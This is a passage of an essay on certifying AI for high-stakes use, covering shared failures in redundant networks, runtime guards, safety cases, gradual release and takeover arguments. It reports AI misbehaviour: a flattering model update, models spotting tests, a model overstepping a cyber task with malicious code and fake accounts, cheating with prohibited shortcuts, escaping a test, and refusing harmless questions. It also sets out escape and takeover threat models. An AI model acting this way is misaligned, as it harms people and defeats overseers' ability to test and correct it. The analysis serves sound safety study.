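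Networks trained on the same data share several such causes. If the images include no wet runways, none of the networks has learned to deal with reflections. If the labellers marked the centreline wrongly in some pictures, all the networks learned from the same mistakes. The runway channels might also share the step that shrinks each picture, which averages the brightest pixels in each small area. Glare or patches of snow could then hide the centreline from all three.

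The experimental evidence on majority voting comes mostly from conventional programs rather than vision networks. In the 27-version experiment that counted against such voting, a few kinds of mistake caused most of the shared failures, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Networks may be more prone to shared failures because they often learn from the same data, whereas the programmers had learned to program separately.

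AI-written programs show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining different language models gave less than half the gain expected if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines a measure of how much of the expected gain is achieved. For example, if single programs are fully correct 80% of the time, independence predicts 90% for a vote, and the vote achieves 84%, then redundancy has delivered 4 of the expected 10 points, or 40%.

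*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. These results concern models that write code, so the percentages don't apply to runway cameras. But Lockfisch and colleagues found errors that all their medical image networks shared, though those networks differed only in their seeds.

The disagreement rule in the GE design doesn't solve this problem. The flight computer must announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten cycles in a row. If two channels share an error and the third is right, the rule doesn't apply, and if all three share it, their agreement looks like confirmation. A different kind of sensor would help more, such as one that follows a radio beam along the runway, because it doesn't depend on light or on the training images. If such a sensor is accurate enough to steer by, though, the manufacturer may not need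 the network.

### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

A delivery drone can hover and a hospital can return to its radiologists, but an airliner that has just touched down at 60 metres per second can't stop at once or wait for help. If the flight computer runs ten cycles a second, the aircraft travels about 60 metres before the computer reports that the channels disagree. A person can then take over in only one of the two versions of the GE design.

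Today's landings have good fallbacks, which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) lists as two pilots, ground-based radio guidance and GPS. The paper also notes that the industry is moving towards single-pilot flights. A neural network that detects runways in camera images is easiest to approve as an addition to these fallbacks, because the crew can ignore it. The same network becomes harder to approve as airlines remove them.

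A car can usually stop, but the guard that checks its network often needs the same perception as the network. A laser scanner can measure that something is 20 metres ahead without any learned component, but a guard that brakes for everything the scanner detects will also brake for plastic bags and spray from lorries. To ignore those and still stop for a child, the guard has to recognise objects, and its developer must then show that it does so reliably.

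### How good the guard has to be

Suppose a network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 flight hours. To bring catastrophic failures down to one in a billion hours, the guard and fallback together may fail on at most one in a million of those occasions:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in a billion.

By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a dangerous output would support the first figure, and three million successful interventions would support the second. At ten simulated interventions per second, the second test takes about three and a half days. Butler and Finelli found this exception for systems that rarely have to act. Engineers can also read and verify a simple guard, so they don't have to rely on the simulation alone.

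The calculation works only if the guard is as reliable when the network fails as it was in testing. This is plausible for the drone, since the guard measures the drone's distance from the boundary in the same way whatever the network does. It is much less plausible for a detector of unfamiliar images, because fog or glare may cause the detector and the network to fail together. If the detector misses a third of the dangerous cases, the rate of dangerous outputs falls only from one in 1,000 hours to one in 3,000.

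The fourth premise, that no other evidence fills the gap left by testing, is therefore false for some systems. If a simple component can recognise danger from trusted measurements and reach a safe state in time, an authority could approve the system for a critical function without evidence that the network itself is extremely reliable. The premise still holds for a system that has to land an aircraft by camera, with no pilot and no independent source of position, because nobody has yet built a guard for it with the necessary evidence.

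## General-purpose models in high-stakes use

A runway network estimates a position from an image, and its developer can list the conditions in which it has to work. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no fixed task and can use the same weights to draft a letter, translate a label or suggest a dose of morphine, depending on what the user types.

### Requirements that come after training

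A hospital that uses a language model might require, for instance, that the model flag any dose too high for the patient's weight. But the developer trained the model before that requirement existed, so the hospital can only test whether the model meets it.

The range of possible inputs is also far too large to divide into boxes and sample. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token messages is

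100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

The hospital could replace free text with a form with fields for the drug, the dose and the patient's weight. This would make testing much easier, but a few lines of ordinary code could then probably do the same job as the model.

Developers shape a model's behaviour in several rounds of training. The model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, then to imitate good example answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass a program's checks. Each round has its own data, hyperparameters and scores, and developers choose most of these by trial and error.

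A small change in one round can have effects that the tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test scores looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that none of its release tests had measured flattery.

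Agents add another difficulty, because each action they take affects what they face next. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time.

### Clinical advice in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' decisions. The tool, AI Consult, reads the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red indicates a possible safety problem, and the clinician must look at the explanation but can disagree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

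The effect on patients is less clear. In the group with the tool, 3.8% of patients later said they didn't feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but chance could explain the difference. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which supplied the model, so an independent trial would be useful.

Here an untrusted model checks a trained clinician's work, the reverse of the delivery drone's arrangement, in which simple code guards an untrusted network. If the model misses a mistake, the patient usually gets the same care as without it, and a false alarm mostly wastes time. A few thousand visits are therefore enough to show whether the tool helps, as long as clinicians don't become less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

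Giving the same kind of model directly to patients is riskier. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, a developer who had tested only the model would have greatly overestimated how well patients would do with it.

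### One right answer or sixteen

A clinic also needs a model that still gives the right answer when a nurse repeats a question or words it differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

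From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the usual single-try accuracy and a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter score.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, maths and rule-following | All 16 right, vision |
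|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models do better than that because their errors are concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and asking such a question again and taking the majority answer won't help.

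Asking a different company's model may not help either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined. More reasoning before answering helps with some tasks but hardly at all with others. Turning down Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its strict score by 42.4 points on maths and rule-following but by only 3.1 on vision.

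These figures probably overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because each question was one that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that models are less consistent than people, since nobody tested whether one person could get all 16 answers right. Individual people, answering one question from each family once, were right 90.8% of the time, below the single-try score of 12 of the models. That figure may be too high, because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved.

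The study is a better guide to choosing between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Part of the larger gap comes from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer harmless questions on 1.6% of tries. A chatbot user can rephrase the question, but if the model refuses during an automatic dose check, the check fails.

### When a model recognises a test

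In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the difference. Researchers found it by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, because test scenarios often contain clues such as implausible details. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency, which would show up in one run in 100. If the model can't detect tests, a harmful one would pass all 300 runs of a test about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs would reduce the assessor's estimate from 10% to about 0.5%. But if the model detects 99% of the tests and behaves well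 in those, only about three runs can reveal the tendency. A harmful model would then pass all 300 about 97% of the time, and 300 clean runs would reduce the estimate only to 9.7%. If the model detected every test, clean runs would not reduce the estimate at all.

The system cards that laboratories publish with new models regularly report signs that the models recognize when they are being tested, and interpretability tools found some signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had not mentioned in its output. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into a related problem when it checked whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research. It found no instances, but cautions that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its method might miss. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that developers also used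 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated them.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, AISI set several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case it describes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped its task in nine of 43 runs.

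*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

Bad behaviour in a test should therefore still count as evidence of a fault, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did so because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

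Some misbehaviour in tests has a more ordinary explanation. Training that rewards a model for its score may also reward it for reaching that score in ways nobody intended. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in another set of AISI's cybersecurity tests tried shortcuts, including some that were explicitly prohibited.

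### What a published safety case claims

OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken up the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which carmakers and the Royal Air Force also use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

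Anthropic has published several documents of this kind. The first was a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic (2025) included reviews by its own stress-testing team and by METR. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The contents of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, show how such an argument fits together:

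1. Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals.
2. Tests before release found no consistent dangerous goals, though they did find some limited misbehaviour in particular contexts.
3. The model could not have undermined those tests.

The second claim depends heavily on the third, because a model that could fool its assessors might have done so to produce the reassuring results. One piece of evidence listed for the third claim is Opus 4.6's limited reliability on complex tasks. Inconsistency makes a model a poor dose checker, but it is reassuring here because a model that often fails at long tasks would probably also fail at a long deception. This evidence gets weaker as models improve, whereas an aircraft manufacturer's safety case normally gets stronger when a component becomes more reliable.

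In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for previous models. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. A safety case should change with new evidence in this way, but a certifier would have trouble using the rating because "low", unlike aviation's permitted rates, doesn't specify how many failures to expect.

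In an outside review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development, and did not think the reasoning adequately supported the conclusion. One problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

A good argument can also fail because a safeguard isn't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters' coverage of those chats. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but anyone who relied on the filters for contractor chats during that period would have been wrong. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request an outside review of the August report, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that it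 had not.

Many of these arguments also rely on catching misbehaviour while models are in use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI describes the ability to monitor models as a core pillar of its safety cases, but expects models' written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as the models improve.

### The case for gradual release

Since tests and safety cases leave so much uncertain, many developers want to release models in stages and learn from what goes wrong. Nearly everyone accepts that developers can't foresee every fault. These developers argue that today's models are weak enough, or well enough contained, for their errors to do limited harm, so developers can find and correct the errors and apply the lessons to the next model. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, they argue, its errors should be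 survivable too.

OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering model fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out stages from isolated research through internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies the same idea to regulation, and recommends setting rules now and strengthening them by "learning from experience".

The AISI incident partly supports the argument. AISI contained the activity about an hour after discovering it, and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. However, the technical report quoted by Willison (2026) dates the activity from 25 to 28 July, so it began three days before AISI noticed. OpenAI's models also broke out of an isolated test in 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both incidents happened during testing, before the stage at which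 a cautious release is supposed to limit harm.

### When the first failure could be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, reject gradual learning for the most powerful systems. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers train an AI by adjusting its weights and can't choose its aims precisely, so a very capable AI will have aims that differ from the ones they intended.
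2. An AI far more capable than people would have reason to prevent them from correcting it, and would be able to.
3. Developers can try out their safety methods only on AIs too weak to do this, but the methods must work on the first one that is strong enough.
4. If the methods fail then, everyone dies, and nobody can learn from the mistake.

Developers built the system by trial and error, but they can't make it safe that way, because the method only works when people survive its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares see no mature theory that could replace trial and error. Like Rahimi, they compare the field to alchemy, and they conclude that governments should stop anyone from building such an AI.

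A weak form of the first premise has good support. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The stronger claim, that a very capable AI's aims will differ enough to be deadly, goes well beyond this. Mythos 5 ignored the limits of its task, but it was pursuing the goal AISI had set. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that an extremely capable AI pursuing an assigned goal without regard for limits would also be dangerous.

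Nobody can test the second premise directly. Critics doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI so much power, since it would also need money, machines and time, and other AI systems might be monitoring it. These objections make the outcome less certain, but it is hard to estimate reliably by how much.

If we accept the first two premises, the last two are hard to deny, and the dispute is about how much developers can learn from weaker systems. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, gave the best reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), before the book appeared. He agrees that developers must succeed on the first attempt that could be catastrophic, but thinks they can learn useful things beforehand. They can provoke deception in weaker models, test remedies, and see which ones keep working as models improve.

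Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software produced results in imperial units and another team's software expected metric ones. Most later Mars missions succeeded, partly because engineers learned from such losses. AI is worse in one respect, because an AI, unlike a probe, might behave well in tests only while it is too weak to succeed at anything else. Lessons from weaker models would then fail for stronger ones, which is where people would need them.

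A good record so far can't show that the next model is safe. Even after twenty generations of models without a catastrophe, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give about a 5% chance that the next one is unsafe, however closely it resembled the earlier ones. Most people wouldn't accept that much risk when boarding an aircraft.

Gradual release is therefore a sound way to deal with flattery, wrong doses and other errors that people can notice and undo. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that an AI that could prevent people from undoing its errors would certainly cause disaster, but they give good reasons to think that nobody could now show in advance that such an AI would be safe. A certifier would refuse approval for that reason alone. Training runs don't currently need a certifier's approval, although OpenAI itself now argues that structured safety documentation should be required before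 a frontier reinforcement learning run continues.
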